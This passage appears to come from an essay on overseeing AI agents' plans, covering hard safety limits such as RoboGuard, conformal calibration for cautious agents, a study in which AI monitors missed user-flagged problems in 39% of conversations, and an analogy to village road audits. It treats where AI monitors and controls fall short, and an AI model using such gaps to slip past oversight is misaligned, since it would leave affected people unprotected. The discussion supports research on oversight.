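A hard limit can prevent some harms without waiting for them to appear. RoboGuard stopped most unsafe robot plans in tests, which shows that this can work when people can write the rules down. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for making agents more cautious while they work. It uses conformal techniques, which set a cut-off from earlier cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the old ones. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that handles thousands of similar requests, but it is a poor one for the first plan of its kind.

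A limit also works only if something measures the outcome. Software can block lorry trips longer than 10 hours, but it can't easily enforce a rule that no patient should feel abandoned.

### Reports from the people affected

The people a plan affects often know things that no sensor or database records. Sun and colleagues' third set of tasks offers some indirect evidence that reports from such people are useful. In those tasks, users' objections defined what the AI monitors had to find. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39% of the conversations, so users noticed problems that the monitors missed.

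Those users had given the agent its task and could complain to it directly. A patient whose clinic closes because of an AI system's plan may have nobody to complain to. Zhu and Cai propose separate channels for such people but don't test them.

The economist Benjamin Olken ran a similar test without AI in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some villages, he arranged for the government to audit every project instead of the usual 4% or so. In others, he encouraged villagers to attend meetings where officials accounted for the money, or to comment anonymously. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost. The audits cut the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points, while encouraging villagers to take part had little effect on average.

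Villagers helped reduce missing wages, which many of them would have lost personally, but not missing materials. Reviewers of AI plans might likewise hear about large personal losses but not about small ones spread across many people. A pharmacist whose insulin hasn't arrived has a strong reason to report it immediately, but ten thousand passengers who each wait three minutes longer for a bus may never complain, so someone has to measure the delay.
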